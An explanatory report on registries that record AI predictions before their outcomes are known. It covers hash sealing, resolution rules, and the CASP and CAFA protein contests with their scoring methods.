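# Registries of AI predictions and recommendations awaiting their outcomes

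## Why some AI outputs cannot be graded when they are produced

A registry of AI predictions and recommendations is a lasting record of AI outputs, each dated and fixed before anyone knows the outcome. The verdict is added beside each output once its outcome is known. The practice is older than today's AI. Forecasting tournaments for people use such records, and so does CASP, a contest in which research groups submit predicted protein shapes before the measured ones are public.

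Registries are worth keeping because some AI outputs can't be graded on the day they are produced. For example, a model might give a new drug a 70% chance of succeeding in a trial whose results are due in perhaps two years. Investors and doctors may act on that estimate in the meantime, and by the time the results come in, it can be hard to establish exactly what the model predicted, which version was running, and what would have counted as success.

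### Proofs, expert opinions and forecasts

Many AI outputs can be graded as soon as they are produced, and mathematical proof is the clearest case. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, usually by software, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the company's model Claude, and it was 17 million lines long, written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

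The proof's 17 million lines were too many for a human to referee, but software could check them. A day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof as correct. Volunteers had confirmed that the hypothesis is stated correctly in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, that the code compiles, that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement, and that several separately written checking programs accept the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports an outside check that compiled all 175,187 files and ran a second, independently written checker over the 1,484,729 declarations on which the theorems depend, with no errors. A rewritten version of about 76,000 lines appeared on November 25 and passed the same kind of test the next day. Because both versions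 could be checked so soon after they appeared, a registry would have had almost nothing to do.

A machine check does not establish whether the formal statement means what the accompanying paper claims, so someone competent has to compare the two. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero. The post also examines the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did.

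That reading is an expert judgment, which is how people grade most AI work, including translations, summaries, legal drafts, and image labels. This works as long as the expert can recognize a good answer on seeing it. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) points out that the "true" labels for image classification and sentiment analysis are usually just what human annotators said. It also mentions the toxicity and stability of molecules as properties for which even experts may have no explicit rule.

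Other outputs, including forecasts and many scientific predictions, can be graded only after a later event or measurement. GNoME, Google DeepMind's system for finding new materials, predicted 2.2 million crystal structures. Laboratories had independently made 736 of them by the time of publication, according to *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026). The chemists Cheetham and Seshadri reviewed the proposals and judged that the overwhelming majority fell short on novelty, feasibility with current technology, or usefulness. An expert can check novelty by looking up known compounds, but finding out whether a particular structure will form in a furnace requires trying to make it.

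### When the experts disagree with the system

Grading an output now by counting experts' disagreement with it as error is reasonable while the experts are clearly better than the system. Once the system may be better than they are, people become "poor proxies for ground truth" (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023, *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*). Ground truth here means the actual outcome or measurement used for grading.

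A little arithmetic shows how the shortcut fails. Take a yes-or-no question on a topic where experts are right with probability *e* and the system with probability *s*, and suppose their errors are independent. If the two disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the chance that it is the system is

*s*(1 − *e*) / [*s*(1 − *e*) + *e*(1 − *s*)].

If experts are right 80% of the time and the system is right 90% of the time, the system is right in about 69% of their disagreements. If the system is right only 70% of the time, that share drops to about 37%. Interpreting a disagreement therefore requires knowing how accurate the system is, which is what the grading was supposed to find out.

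When doctors reject a model's answer, the model may be wrong or may have noticed something they missed. A developer who cites the rejection as a sign of superhuman insight has no more evidence than a doctor who cites it as a sign of error.

Asking more experts or models whether a claim is true can add little evidence. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman considers a layperson facing experts who disagree. He argues that a second expert who agrees with the first adds evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. Disciples who would follow their teacher either way add nothing, however many there are. Agreement between AI models may be similarly weak evidence. *Agentic AI Scientists* reports an experiment in which 12 frontier models from four providers proposed new hypotheses extending 102 published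 papers. On the materials-science papers, outputs from different providers had an average similarity of 0.64, compared with 0.72 for repeated outputs of a single model. On the biology papers, the figures were 0.69 and 0.76. This similarity is a reason to doubt that a second model's agreement is independent evidence, although it does not show that the models make the same errors.

Some mistakes can be found without knowing the correct answer. Fluri and colleagues looked for answers that contradict one another. They found that a chess engine gave opposite valuations to equivalent positions, and that GPT-4 predicted sports records would improve and then worsen. At least one answer in each such set must be wrong. The method cannot confirm that an answer is right, because a forecaster's answers can be consistent with one another and still be wrong.

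Goldman thinks a layperson's best evidence about whom to trust may be the experts' track records. Using those records seems to require the layperson to grade answers in a field they do not understand. Goldman replies that a claim laypeople cannot check at one time can be easy for them to check later. Only an astronomer can work out the date of an eclipse, but anyone can look up on that day and see whether it happens. A registry of AI outputs also relies on claims becoming easier to check over time.

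### The life of one entry

An entry records one output, its date, the version of the system that made it and the rule for grading it. Suppose that on March 1, 2027, an invented model, Juniper 2.1, gives a 70% chance that an asthma drug will beat placebo in its final-stage trial.

The log entry needs a resolution rule alongside the 70% forecast, stating in advance what observation will settle it and who will assess that observation. This forecast could resolve yes if the sponsor's first public report, on or before December 31, 2028, shows a statistically significant reduction in severe attacks. It would resolve no if the report shows no such reduction, or if the sponsor stops the trial because the drug is not working. It would receive no grade if the trial stops for an unrelated reason or no report appears in time. A named trial statistician would decide. If the rule left every halted trial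 ungraded, the record would omit some of the model's failures. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, compares its resolution criteria to a legal contract, because two careful readers who understand a question differently are forecasting different things.

Even a small project can log its predictions. *AIMM* (Neela, 2025) describes a tool for spotting stock manipulation that stores each prediction with a timestamp and model version and joins it to the correct label when one arrives. In its most striking result, the tool flagged GameStop 22 days before the stock's January 2021 peak, but Neela obtained this retrospectively from archived prices and synthetic social-media data, not from the log. Prospective entries, which are logged before the outcome exists or is known, make it much harder to fool oneself.

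The next step is sealing, which makes it possible to show later that nobody altered the entry. A common tool is a hash, a short string computed from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the string, and nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the text. Juniper's keepers can therefore publish the hash in March and the forecast whenever they like. *sealed predictions a solution*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that published hashes are not sufficient by themselves. One weakness is that a forecaster could publish the hash of a "yes" and the hash of a "no", and later reveal only the correct one.

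It also matters who records when a prediction was made. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), a study of groups of language models, recorded timestamps and hashes of its predictions in the project's own repository, and describes these as "local records, not a third-party time stamp". *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026), a study of safety classifiers, kept a registry of 137 entries, of which 107 contain a prediction. For two predictions marked as having held, the prediction, its score and the results all first appear in the same saved batch of changes. The repository therefore cannot show which came first, though an outside timestamp would have. The paper discloses this and rests none of its main claims on the two predictions.

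Sealing a prediction is of little use if the result was already public. *CT Open* (2026), a platform that scores AI predictions of clinical-trial results, found it surprisingly difficult to establish when a result became public. Official trial registries can lag by years, and the first mention may be in an obscure article. The platform therefore uses repeated AI-run web searches to find the earliest mention.

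Juniper's forecast is now pending, meaning it has been logged but not yet confirmed or refuted. In October 2027 a panel of lung specialists calls it far too optimistic, but it stays pending. In January 2028 a new version, Juniper 3.0, puts the chance at 55%. The new forecast gets its own entry, and the original entry stays unchanged.

On November 14, 2028 the sponsor reports a significant reduction in severe attacks. The statistician is the adjudicator (the person, body or program that applies the resolution rule) and marks the entry "yes" after comparing the report with the rule. The entry is now resolved, meaning graded against an outcome. If the sponsor had run out of money in 2027 and abandoned the trial, the statistician would have marked the entry void, meaning closed without a grade because no usable outcome appeared. A faulty question can also make an entry void. Metaculus scores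 neither kind of question but labels them differently. A question is "Ambiguous" when nobody can establish what happened, and "Annulled" when the facts are clear but the question did not provide for them.

Scoring turns the verdict into a number. Under the Brier score, one common formula, a 70% forecast of something that then happens scores 0.18 on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). If the drug had failed, the score would have been 0.98. We can't learn much about Juniper from either score alone, because events that deserve a 70% forecast fail to happen three times in ten.

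The last step is to publish the original text, the evidence, the verdict and the score together, for bad results as well as good ones. Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* explains that nobody can delete a forecast on the site, because people would otherwise remove the ones about to score badly. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a protocol for auditing AI research agents, guards against a similar temptation. It sets a total allowance for false positives in advance, and every audit uses up part of it once started, even if the audit is never finished.

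### Similar records and similar proposals

The word "registry" already has another use in AI policy. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments keep a central database of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Developers would register a model before deployment, giving its size, the computing power and data used to train it, its evaluation results and its security measures, and would confirm or update the information twice a year. A regulator could use the database to find out which models exist and who is responsible for them, but not whether Juniper was right about the asthma drug.

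Incident databases, such as the US Food and Drug Administration's FAERS for drugs and MAUDE for medical devices, collect reports after something has gone wrong. People do not file reports when a product works as it should, so these databases cannot yield a success rate. A registry of outputs can yield one because it records outputs before anyone knows which will fail.

A benchmark with an answer key gives a grade within minutes, but its answers already exist and may have leaked into the model's training data. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in its own retrospective test. It describes a stronger future version that would timestamp the model, the prompts and the forecasts before anyone collects the papers to be predicted.

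"Deferred adjudication registry" is a descriptive label for records like the one that held Juniper's forecast. No institution goes by that name, and no published proposal appears to use it. The closest proposal, in *Agentic AI Scientists*, would require AI systems doing science to register each hypothesis in a public, machine-readable repository before any simulation or automated laboratory test begins. An automated pipeline could do this with a single call to the repository, which would remove most of the extra work that deters human researchers from registering. The proposal builds on preregistration, the practice of publishing a hypothesis before running the experiment. *Reproducibility* (2025) also recommends preregistration for AI research, so that reviewers can tell real predictions from explanations made up afterwards.

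Other projects cover forecasts. *Foresight Arena* (2026) scores AI agents' forecasts of real-world events and keeps the record on a blockchain to make tampering difficult. *Save 2050* (2026) proposes a worldwide system in which any person, institution or AI model could register a prediction, and later predictions could cite or contradict earlier ones. Two small websites have the names closest to this report's subject. Forecast Registry proposes that insurers use sealed and scored forecasts to validate their AI models, and Calibration Ledger is intended to score AI models alongside human forecasters and analyst firms.

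## Sealing predictions before the answer is known: the protein-structure contests

The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) is a contest, held every two years since 1994, that collects predictions of protein shapes and then grades them. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Measuring the shape in a laboratory can take months or years, but the order of the amino acids, called the sequence, is easy to obtain. Researchers have therefore long tried to compute the shape from the sequence.

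CASP relies on blind prediction, which means that predictors submit their predictions before they can see the answer. Testing a program on published structures is less reliable because its developers may have tuned it on those same structures, perhaps without meaning to, and a good score would then mostly reflect memory. The test is still blind if a laboratory has already determined the structure, as long as none of the predictors can see it.

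### How a round works

Each round depends on laboratories offering the organizers "targets", which are structures they are about to solve or have solved but not yet published. According to PDBj, a laboratory can do this by marking a structure as a CASP target when depositing it in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured structures, with an eight-week hold on its release. CASP requires the laboratories to keep the data out of papers, preprints, conference materials and the public archive until the modeling phase ends. In return, it invites them to co-author papers about the targets. Laboratories supplied 1,300 targets over the first sixteen rounds.

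The organizers then publish the sequence, and teams have a limited time to submit predictions. According to CASP's *Questions and Answers*, teams usually get two weeks for targets open to everyone, while targets for fully automatic servers usually close after 72 hours. For RNA, a chain molecule related to DNA, CASP (2026) planned shorter windows in its 17th round because laboratories can now obtain some of those structures quickly. The first RNA targets stayed open for two days, which left less time for the answer to leak.

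A group may normally submit up to five models of a target and labels one of them "1". CASP's *TS Analysis* offers one ranking based on the models labeled "1" and another based on each group's best models. The first ranking is the harder test, because the group has to pick its best guess before seeing the answer. Most groups are still poor at picking their best model, according to *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment*, the official evaluation of single proteins in the 2024 round.

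For the 17th round, the laboratories had to deliver their measured coordinates by September 1, 2026. Independent assessors then compared the models with the measurements. CASP bars assessors from competing in the part of the contest they grade and tells participants not to contact them directly. The assessors reuse the previous round's criteria where they can, but may add measures they consider appropriate. This is looser than a resolution rule fixed in advance, since an assessor could in principle choose a measure that favors some of the models. The main protection is that CASP publishes the predictions and the numerical results, so anyone who distrusts a measure can try another. In 2019 the organizers recalculated the results of the first nine rounds with newer comparison programs.

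Some targets are never graded. In the 2018 round, CASP13, the organizers released 75 targets and canceled eight. Either no structure had arrived by the time of the assessment, or relevant structural information had become public before the prediction season ended (Lepore, Kryshtafovych and colleagues, 2019, *Target highlights in CASP13*). In a registry, these eight targets, about 11% of the round, would be void entries.

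CASP's more recent *Target List* (2026) shows two cancellations among 66 entries for RNA, DNA and their complexes. The organizers withdrew one target a day after releasing it, because another group's structure had become public. They withdrew the other because its sequence was wrong, but only on August 30, fifteen days after its final deadline, so any team that had submitted a model had wasted its work.

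Voiding a leaked target is fair to everyone, but voiding targets that laboratories failed to solve in time could bias the results slightly if proteins that are hard to measure also tend to be hard to predict.

### Scoring a shape

A predicted shape is never simply right or wrong, so CASP needs a score for closeness. The usual one for single proteins is GDT_TS, short for "global distance test, total score". A program lays the predicted chain over the measured one and looks at one carbon atom in each amino acid. It finds the largest percentage of these atoms that it can bring within 1 ångström of their measured positions, and repeats the search for 2, 4 and 8 ångströms. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a meter. Neighboring atoms of this kind in a chain are about 3.8 ångströms apart.) The score is the average of the four percentages:

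GDT_TS = (*P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₄ + *P*₈) / 4.

Suppose a protein has 100 amino acids, and the program can bring 60 of them within 1 ångström, 80 within 2, 92 within 4 and all 100 within 8. The score is (60 + 80 + 92 + 100) / 4 = 83. Some papers would write this as 0.83.

The averaging limits how much one bad region can lower the score. For example, a model might place 80 of 100 amino acids perfectly but put each of the last 20 30 ångströms from where it belongs. Its GDT_TS would be 80. Another common measure, root-mean-square deviation (RMSD), is the square root of the average squared distance. With the correct part aligned, this model's RMSD would be about 13 ångströms, which could make the whole model appear wrong.

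### AlphaFold2 and the plateau after it

In CASP13, the best model of one part of a human protein called RFWD3 scored 72. It came from DeepMind, which had entered its first AlphaFold system under the group name A7D. The structural biologists who had measured the protein were pleased with the result.

Two years later, DeepMind entered AlphaFold2 in CASP14. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) report in *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14* that its average GDT_TS over 96 targets was 0.88, with a typical error of about 1.5 ångströms along the protein's backbone. On one target, T1029, its best model scored only 0.47, which led the researchers to re-examine the laboratory data. Many of the models were about as accurate as experiments. DeepMind had submitted its models before the measured structures were public, and other people graded them. The same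 claim based only on a company's own tests would have met with a lot of doubt.

By CASP16, in 2024, single proteins were no longer much of a test. The round drew 110 research groups and more than 128,000 submissions, and the assessors found that at least one group had predicted the overall fold correctly for each single-protein target. In their overview, *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (2026), the organizers Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues report almost no improvement in the best scores since 2022. They think that, for most proteins, the models already agree with the measurements about as well as experimental error allows. If so, GDT_TS is no longer much use for distinguishing good methods from better ones on ordinary proteins. In CASP's *groups analysis* for the round, the top four groups had average scores between 87.1 and 87.6.

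Predictions in other areas had plenty of room to improve, including those for immune complexes, in which an antibody binds its target. Prediction programs look for signs that two touching surfaces evolved together, which an antibody and its target usually haven't. The most successful group combined AlphaFold with an older physics-based method and still did badly on three of the eight targets. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* classifies more than 30% of all protein-complex targets as highly challenging, and each group got only about a quarter of those right.

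Predictions of RNA structure were worse. When no similar structure was already known, almost every submission was poor, and the best deep-learning entries did no better than traditional methods. CASP's organizers point out that these results came after claims that deep learning had solved the problem. Such claims can go unrefuted for a long time when researchers design their own tests.

Results for drug-like molecules bound to proteins were mixed. The assessors ran AlphaFold3 as a comparison, and it placed the molecules with a median error of just over 1 ångström. Kryshtafovych and colleagues estimate that about half of its results would be good enough for a chemist deciding what to make next. Predictions of how tightly each molecule binds were much less successful. Their rank correlation with the measured values (Kendall's τ) was 0.42, which means about 71% of pairs were in the right order,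 compared with 50% for guessing. Teams did no better when they tried again with the measured structures. Abriata and Dal Peraro (2025) call these binding predictions "totally unreliable" in *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction*.

Proteins and other molecules that switch between several shapes were also difficult. The assessors counted five partial successes among ten such targets, and only one of the five included an accurate model of a previously unknown shape.

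The good results for drug-like molecules came from blind targets, but many of these were not very new. The proteins were well-known drug targets, and the public archive already held fragments resembling many of the compounds. A blind test rules out copying the answer, but it can still be easy if the answer resembles something in the training data. Kryshtafovych and colleagues cite a separate study in which the accuracy of such prediction methods fell dramatically on novel complexes.

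### The 2026 round

For CASP17 the organizers sought harder targets. As a rule of thumb, they told laboratories that a structure AlphaFold3 can already model well probably doesn't belong in the contest, but "if it struggles, we want it." They asked for targets including immune complexes, RNA without known relatives, and very large proteins. Harder targets make the contest more useful, but they also make average scores hard to compare between rounds, so a lower average in 2026 would not show that methods had got worse.

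Partway through the season, CASP (2026) counted 269 registered groups, 74 of them automatic servers. The prediction season was over by September 11, and the assessors' results were due on November 29, the day before the conference in Rome was to start.

Mao and Yang (2026) reported some of the winners that day in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. One winning team combined Wei Zheng's group at Nankai University with the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin. Its system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs and selects among their candidate structures. It placed first in the overall scores for single proteins, for immune complexes and for protein complexes as a whole. It also placed first at predicting how many copies of each chain a complex contains, which the organizers had withheld in the first stage.

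The supercomputing center, which is half of the winning team, supplied the news, and the report gives rankings without scores. The missing scores matter most for immune complexes, because a group can come first in a category where everyone does badly. We therefore can't tell from the ranking whether anyone has overcome the failures of 2024. For single proteins, first place may also mean little if the leading groups are again within half a point of each other.

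### Who pays for the grading

CASP divides the work so that competitors in a category neither hold the answers nor grade the models. The contest had long relied on a grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), but in July 2025 the press reported that the money had run out. A user called boboviz copied the reports into *CASP17?* (2025), a message-board thread at the volunteer computing project Rosetta@home. According to these reports, the organizers had asked the NIH in 2024 to renew their $800,000 grant and had received no assurance about the contest's future. Emergency money from the University of California, Davis, would last until August 8, and the university had told the two researchers who ran the program that their jobs would end within weeks.

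Later that month John Moult, a co-founder of CASP, told the news outlet STAT that Google DeepMind would make a one-time gift to support the contest for about a year. He did not disclose the amount. The CASP17 website names the NIH's institute for general medical sciences as its sponsor, without giving dates.

So a company that had competed in the contest, and owed much of AlphaFold's reputation to it, paid to keep it open. DeepMind's John Jumper, who led the work on AlphaFold2, also sits on CASP's scientific advisory board, alongside academics who develop rival methods. This is a conflict of interest, but there is no sign that it changed any score. Changing one would be difficult because outside laboratories supply the answers and anyone can download the models and grade them again.

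A donor could more easily influence what the contest tests and how frankly the organizers describe the results. The evidence on both points is fairly reassuring. After the gift, the organizers built CASP17 around the weaknesses of AlphaFold and similar systems, and in their announcement they described immune complexes as "a major failure area for current deep learning methods". A company seeking good publicity would presumably have wanted easier targets.

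The near-closure seems the more serious warning for anyone planning a registry. CASP's predictions are pending for a few months at most, yet the contest almost lost its staff between two rounds. A registry holding a forecast like Juniper's, which is pending for nearly two years, needs to still have funded staff when the outcome is known.

### Sealing a forecast with a hash

CASP teams submit their models to the organizers and trust them not to alter the files or show them to rivals. Cryptographers use a method called a commitment, which removes most of the need for that trust by publishing a hash of the forecast first and the forecast itself later.

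*Foresight Arena*, the blockchain contest for AI forecasters, works this way. Its questions come from Polymarket, a prediction market on which people bet on real events. In each round an AI agent assigns a probability to each of several yes-or-no questions. Before the deadline it computes

*c* = hash(round number, probabilities, salt)

and posts *c* on the blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly. The ledger provides an outside date for the forecast. After the deadline the agent reveals its probabilities and the salt, and a program on the blockchain recomputes the hash and compares it with the posted one. Scoring waits until the questions resolve.

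The salt is a secret, random 32-byte number, and without it the seal would be easy to break. *Foresight Arena* stores each probability as a whole number from 0 to 10,000, so for a single question a rival could hash all 10,001 possibilities to find the match. Seven questions would take longer, but agents may well prefer round numbers. If they use only whole percentages from 1 to 99, a machine that tries a billion combinations per second would get through all of them, about 93 trillion, in about 26 hours. The salt multiplies the work by roughly 10⁷⁷.

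Each forecast's score is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. This is half the Brier score on the 0-to-2 scale used for Juniper. *Foresight Arena* also compares each agent with the market by subtracting its score from the market's, so an agent that copies the market price gets zero. If the market price implies a 60% chance, the agent says 80% and the event happens, the market scores 0.16 and the agent 0.04, which puts the agent ahead by 0.12.

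The designers calculate that an 80% chance of detecting an agent whose true average lead is 0.02 requires about 350 resolved forecasts, and that a lead of 0.01 requires about four times as many. Their April 2026 paper illustrates the scoring with a simulation and leaves the live results for a later version.

When a revealed forecast matches its hash, we know that the forecast existed by the date on the ledger and hasn't changed since, but not who or what produced it. A developer could post a person's forecast under a model's name, or use a newer version of the model than the one advertised. The hash also doesn't show that the answer was still secret at the time, which is why CASP needs its confidentiality rules.

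The hash also can't show that this was the only forecast. The trick of sealing both a "yes" and a "no" works for longer lists too, since ten yes-or-no questions have only 1,024 possible sets of answers. If a developer runs just 20 accounts that answer the ten questions by tossing coins, there is about a 68% chance that at least one gets eight or more right, and its hashes will be genuine.

*Foresight Arena* promises a track record that "cannot be falsified or selectively reported". This is plausible for a single account, because the ledger keeps every hash the account has posted and a missing reveal would be visible. But anyone with an Ethereum address can register, and participants don't need to hold cryptocurrency to pay fees. One developer could enter 20 agents under 20 addresses and advertise only the best. This would still be possible if everyone had to reveal their predictions before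 the questions resolved, although that rule would stop an agent from hiding its failures after the fact.

CASP also lets a laboratory enter several times. The top three groups for single proteins in CASP16 all came from the Yang lab, but their names made the connection obvious, and all three appear in the same public table. A registry that relies on hashes would similarly need to tie every account to a known developer and display the total number of sealed forecasts. It could also give the worst possible score to any forecast that its owner fails to reveal. Somebody would still have to check who the developers are, so the registry would need a trusted keeper for that.

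## Telling a pending entry from a wrong one

CASP cancels a target if no laboratory delivers its structure in time, which works because most of the answers arrive within months. Many other predictions take much longer to check. Suppose a model predicts that a certain protein helps to repair DNA, and five years later no laboratory has confirmed it. The prediction may be wrong, or nobody may have run the right experiment. A registry will underrate a good system if it counts every such entry as wrong, but ignoring them all may hide a bad system's mistakes.

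### Grading only what laboratories have found

The Critical Assessment of Functional Annotation (CAFA), a contest held about every three years for programs that predict what proteins do, has faced this problem since 2010. In *Community-Wide Evaluation of Computational Function Prediction*, two of its organizers, Friedberg and Radivojac (2016), explain why they did not follow CASP, which asks laboratories to hold back their results. Biologists like to publish newly discovered functions quickly, and most laboratories study only one or a few proteins, whereas the contest needs hundreds.

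CAFA relies instead on the growth of public databases. The organizers release a long list of proteins whose functions no experiment has yet established, and teams have several months to submit predictions, each with a score for how likely it is. The organizers then wait while laboratories publish findings and database curators record them. They grade predictions only for the proteins that have gained an experimental finding by then.

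Only 866 of 50,000 target proteins (1.7%) gained an experimentally confirmed function in the first round, and 3,681 of about 100,000 (3.7%) did in the second. These proteins are not a random sample, because medical interest steers research toward functions related to health, and large automated experiments add many rather general findings. A program that is good at predicting frequently reported functions will therefore appear more accurate than it is.

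All the predictions use the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary with separate parts for a protein's molecular function, the biological process it contributes to and its location in the cell. The terms form a hierarchy, so a program that predicts "DNA binding" has also predicted "nucleic acid binding".

### Precision, recall and F-max

For one protein, let *P* be the set of terms that a program predicts and *T* the set that experiments have established. Precision is the share of the predicted terms that are correct, and recall is the share of the established terms that the program predicted:

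precision = |*P* ∩ *T*| / |*P*|

recall = |*P* ∩ *T*| / |*T*|.

In Friedberg and Radivojac's example, a program predicts five terms, experiments have established three, and two terms are on both lists. Precision is 2/5 = 0.4 and recall is 2/3 = 0.667. The usual way to combine them is the harmonic mean, called F1, which is low if either of them is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.5.

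Each prediction comes with a score, so graders also need a cutoff above which it counts. A higher cutoff usually gives better precision and worse recall. CAFA tries every cutoff from 0.01 to 1.00, averages precision and recall over the proteins at each one, and reports the highest F value, called F-max. This is slightly generous, since nobody could have known the best cutoff in advance. *An expanded evaluation of protein function prediction methods* (Jiang, Oron and colleagues, 2016) reported that the top programs in the second round reached an F-max of about 0.6 for molecular function and just under 0.4 for biological process.

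### The open-world problem

In the example, the formula counts three of the program's five predictions as false positives, but we know only that they are missing from the database. Škunca and Dessimoz point out in *Phylogenetic Profiling* (2015) that a protein can have several functions, and that a missing record is not evidence that a function is absent. Biologists call this the open-world problem. The problem is worse because databases rarely record that a protein lacks a function, according to Youngs, Penfold-Brown and colleagues in *Negative Example Selection for Protein Function Prediction* (2014). Most of CAFA's "false positives" are therefore pending entries that the score counts as refuted.

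This can change which program wins. Suppose a more cautious program predicts only two terms for the same protein, both among the three established ones. Laboratories then confirm two of the bolder program's three extra predictions, one after the other.

| Established terms | F1 of the bold program | F1 of the cautious program |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.57 |

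The cautious program scores higher if the two are graded early and the bold one if they are graded late, though neither has changed its predictions. New findings can also lower a score. If the fourth established term had been one that neither program predicted, the bold program's score would have dropped from 0.50 to 0.44. Jiang, Clark and colleagues (2014) show in *The impact of incomplete knowledge on the evaluation of protein function prediction* that later findings can move the F-measure in either direction, depending partly on the program's precision and recall.

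Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. In *The impact of incomplete knowledge on evaluation*, Huttenhower, Hibbs and colleagues (2009) studied programs that predict which yeast genes help to build mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply most of its energy. They tested the predictions comprehensively in the laboratory and found that the programs were better than they had seemed when judged against incomplete records. Those records had led to some programs being underrated more than others, so comparisons between them were misleading, even when the programs had learned from the same data. But Friedberg and Radivojac think that the effect on CAFA "has not been substantial". They argue that CAFA's measures are fairly robust, and that newly discovered functions are often surprising ones that few programs would have predicted anyway.

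The fourth round, CAFA4, is a much larger test of whether waiting changes the result, covering 148 methods from 70 research groups and 46,205 proteins. The organizers let findings accumulate for five years, the longest wait in any round. *On the state of protein function prediction* (Ramola, De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rankings were stable over those years in the traditional tests. This gives some support to ranking systems after a short wait, but the database is still incomplete after five years. If laboratories keep favoring the same kinds of function, a ranking could be stable but wrong. The yeast study had laboratory tests that could detect this.

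The rankings were less stable for partly known proteins, which CAFA has only recently begun to grade. These proteins had experimental findings in one part of the Gene Ontology before the deadline and gained more in the same part afterwards. Most well-studied proteins are presumably partly known, with some functions established and others undiscovered. A program could score well on them by repeating the database, so Protea, a software project that follows CAFA's scoring, leaves out the terms that were already known.

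Programs did worse on these proteins in CAFA4. *Advances in Protein Function Prediction from the Fifth CAFA Challenge* (De Paolis Kaluza, Ramola and colleagues, 2026), the report on the next round, also concludes that the field needs methods that make better use of what is already known about a protein to predict what biologists will discover next. It checks the contest's design by grading the predictions against a strict set of unpublished findings, and again at several database releases between the deadline and the final grading.

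### Grading the same predictions again

A contest graded once every few years needs a cutoff date, and a correct prediction confirmed a month after that date still counts as an error. CAFA's organizers have sometimes gone back to old predictions. In the second round, they graded the stored first-round predictions alongside the new ones, using proteins that had been targets in both rounds. The five best newer methods beat the five best older ones. The comparison was possible only because the organizers had kept the ungraded predictions.

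In August, *LAFA* (Phan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) described a server of the same name that makes such regrading routine. Developers submit their programs in sealed software packages that cannot reach the internet. The server runs each program to obtain its predictions and grades them again whenever the main database of findings has a new release, about every eight weeks. Users can compare any two dates, for example to see whether a program that led after four months still led after eight. If a developer retrains a program, the new version gets its own predictions and the old one stays for comparison, much as Juniper 3.0 got a separate entry.

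LAFA is still small. It began with three prediction programs, four simple baselines and 7,401 proteins, although Phan and colleagues plan to cover all of the roughly 550,000 proteins in Swiss-Prot, a database that experts curate by hand. They produced the first predictions retrospectively, on proteins that had already gained findings between September 2025 and March 2026. The programs had no access to those findings, so the test is reasonable, but it lacks the outside proof of timing that a sealed prediction has.

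A registry has the advantage that its verdicts don't have to be final. An entry can be pending in the 2027 results and confirmed in the 2029 results, and both correctly reflect what people knew at the time. Because verdicts can change, each published score needs a date.

### What 60 pending entries leave open

Regrading helps only once findings arrive. In the meantime a registry can still calculate how good or bad a system could possibly be. Suppose it holds 100 entries from one model, of which outcomes have confirmed 30 and refuted 10, while 60 are pending. If all the pending entries turn out to be wrong, the success rate is 30%. If they all turn out to be right, it is 90%. In general, with *c* confirmed and *u* pending entries out of *n*,

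*c* / *n* ≤ success rate ≤ (*c* + *u*) / *n*.

The gap between the bounds equals the share of entries still pending, here 60 percentage points. The formula assumes only that the verdicts given so far are correct.

A developer would probably prefer to count only the resolved entries, which gives 30 right out of 40, or 75%. This is the true rate only if 45 of the 60 pending entries are also right, and there may be no reason to expect that. If the model were right half the time, and 60% of its right predictions but only 20% of its wrong ones had resolved, the registry would show the same 30 confirmations, 10 refutations and 60 pending entries. An 85% success rate would also fit this record if about 35% of the right predictions and 67% of the wrong ones had resolved.

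Protein databases seem closer to the first case, because they record the functions biologists have found but seldom record when biologists looked for a function and didn't find it. Counting only the resolved entries would then make the predictor look more accurate than it is.

The bounds can be too wide to be of much use. In CAFA's first round, more than 98% of the target proteins gained no finding, so a program's success rate over the whole list could have been almost anything. The organizers could still compare programs on the 866 proteins that did gain one, but the results covered only those proteins.

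### AI answers to unsolved questions

*UQ*, short for "Unsolved Questions", applies the same idea to language models. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) started with about three million unanswered questions from 80 sites on Stack Exchange, a network where people post questions for others to answer. They kept those at least two years old with many views and votes. Language models filtered out questions that seemed vague, easy or subjective, and people picked the final 500, most of them in mathematics and science. AI models then answered these, and the answers went on a public website where experts can review them.

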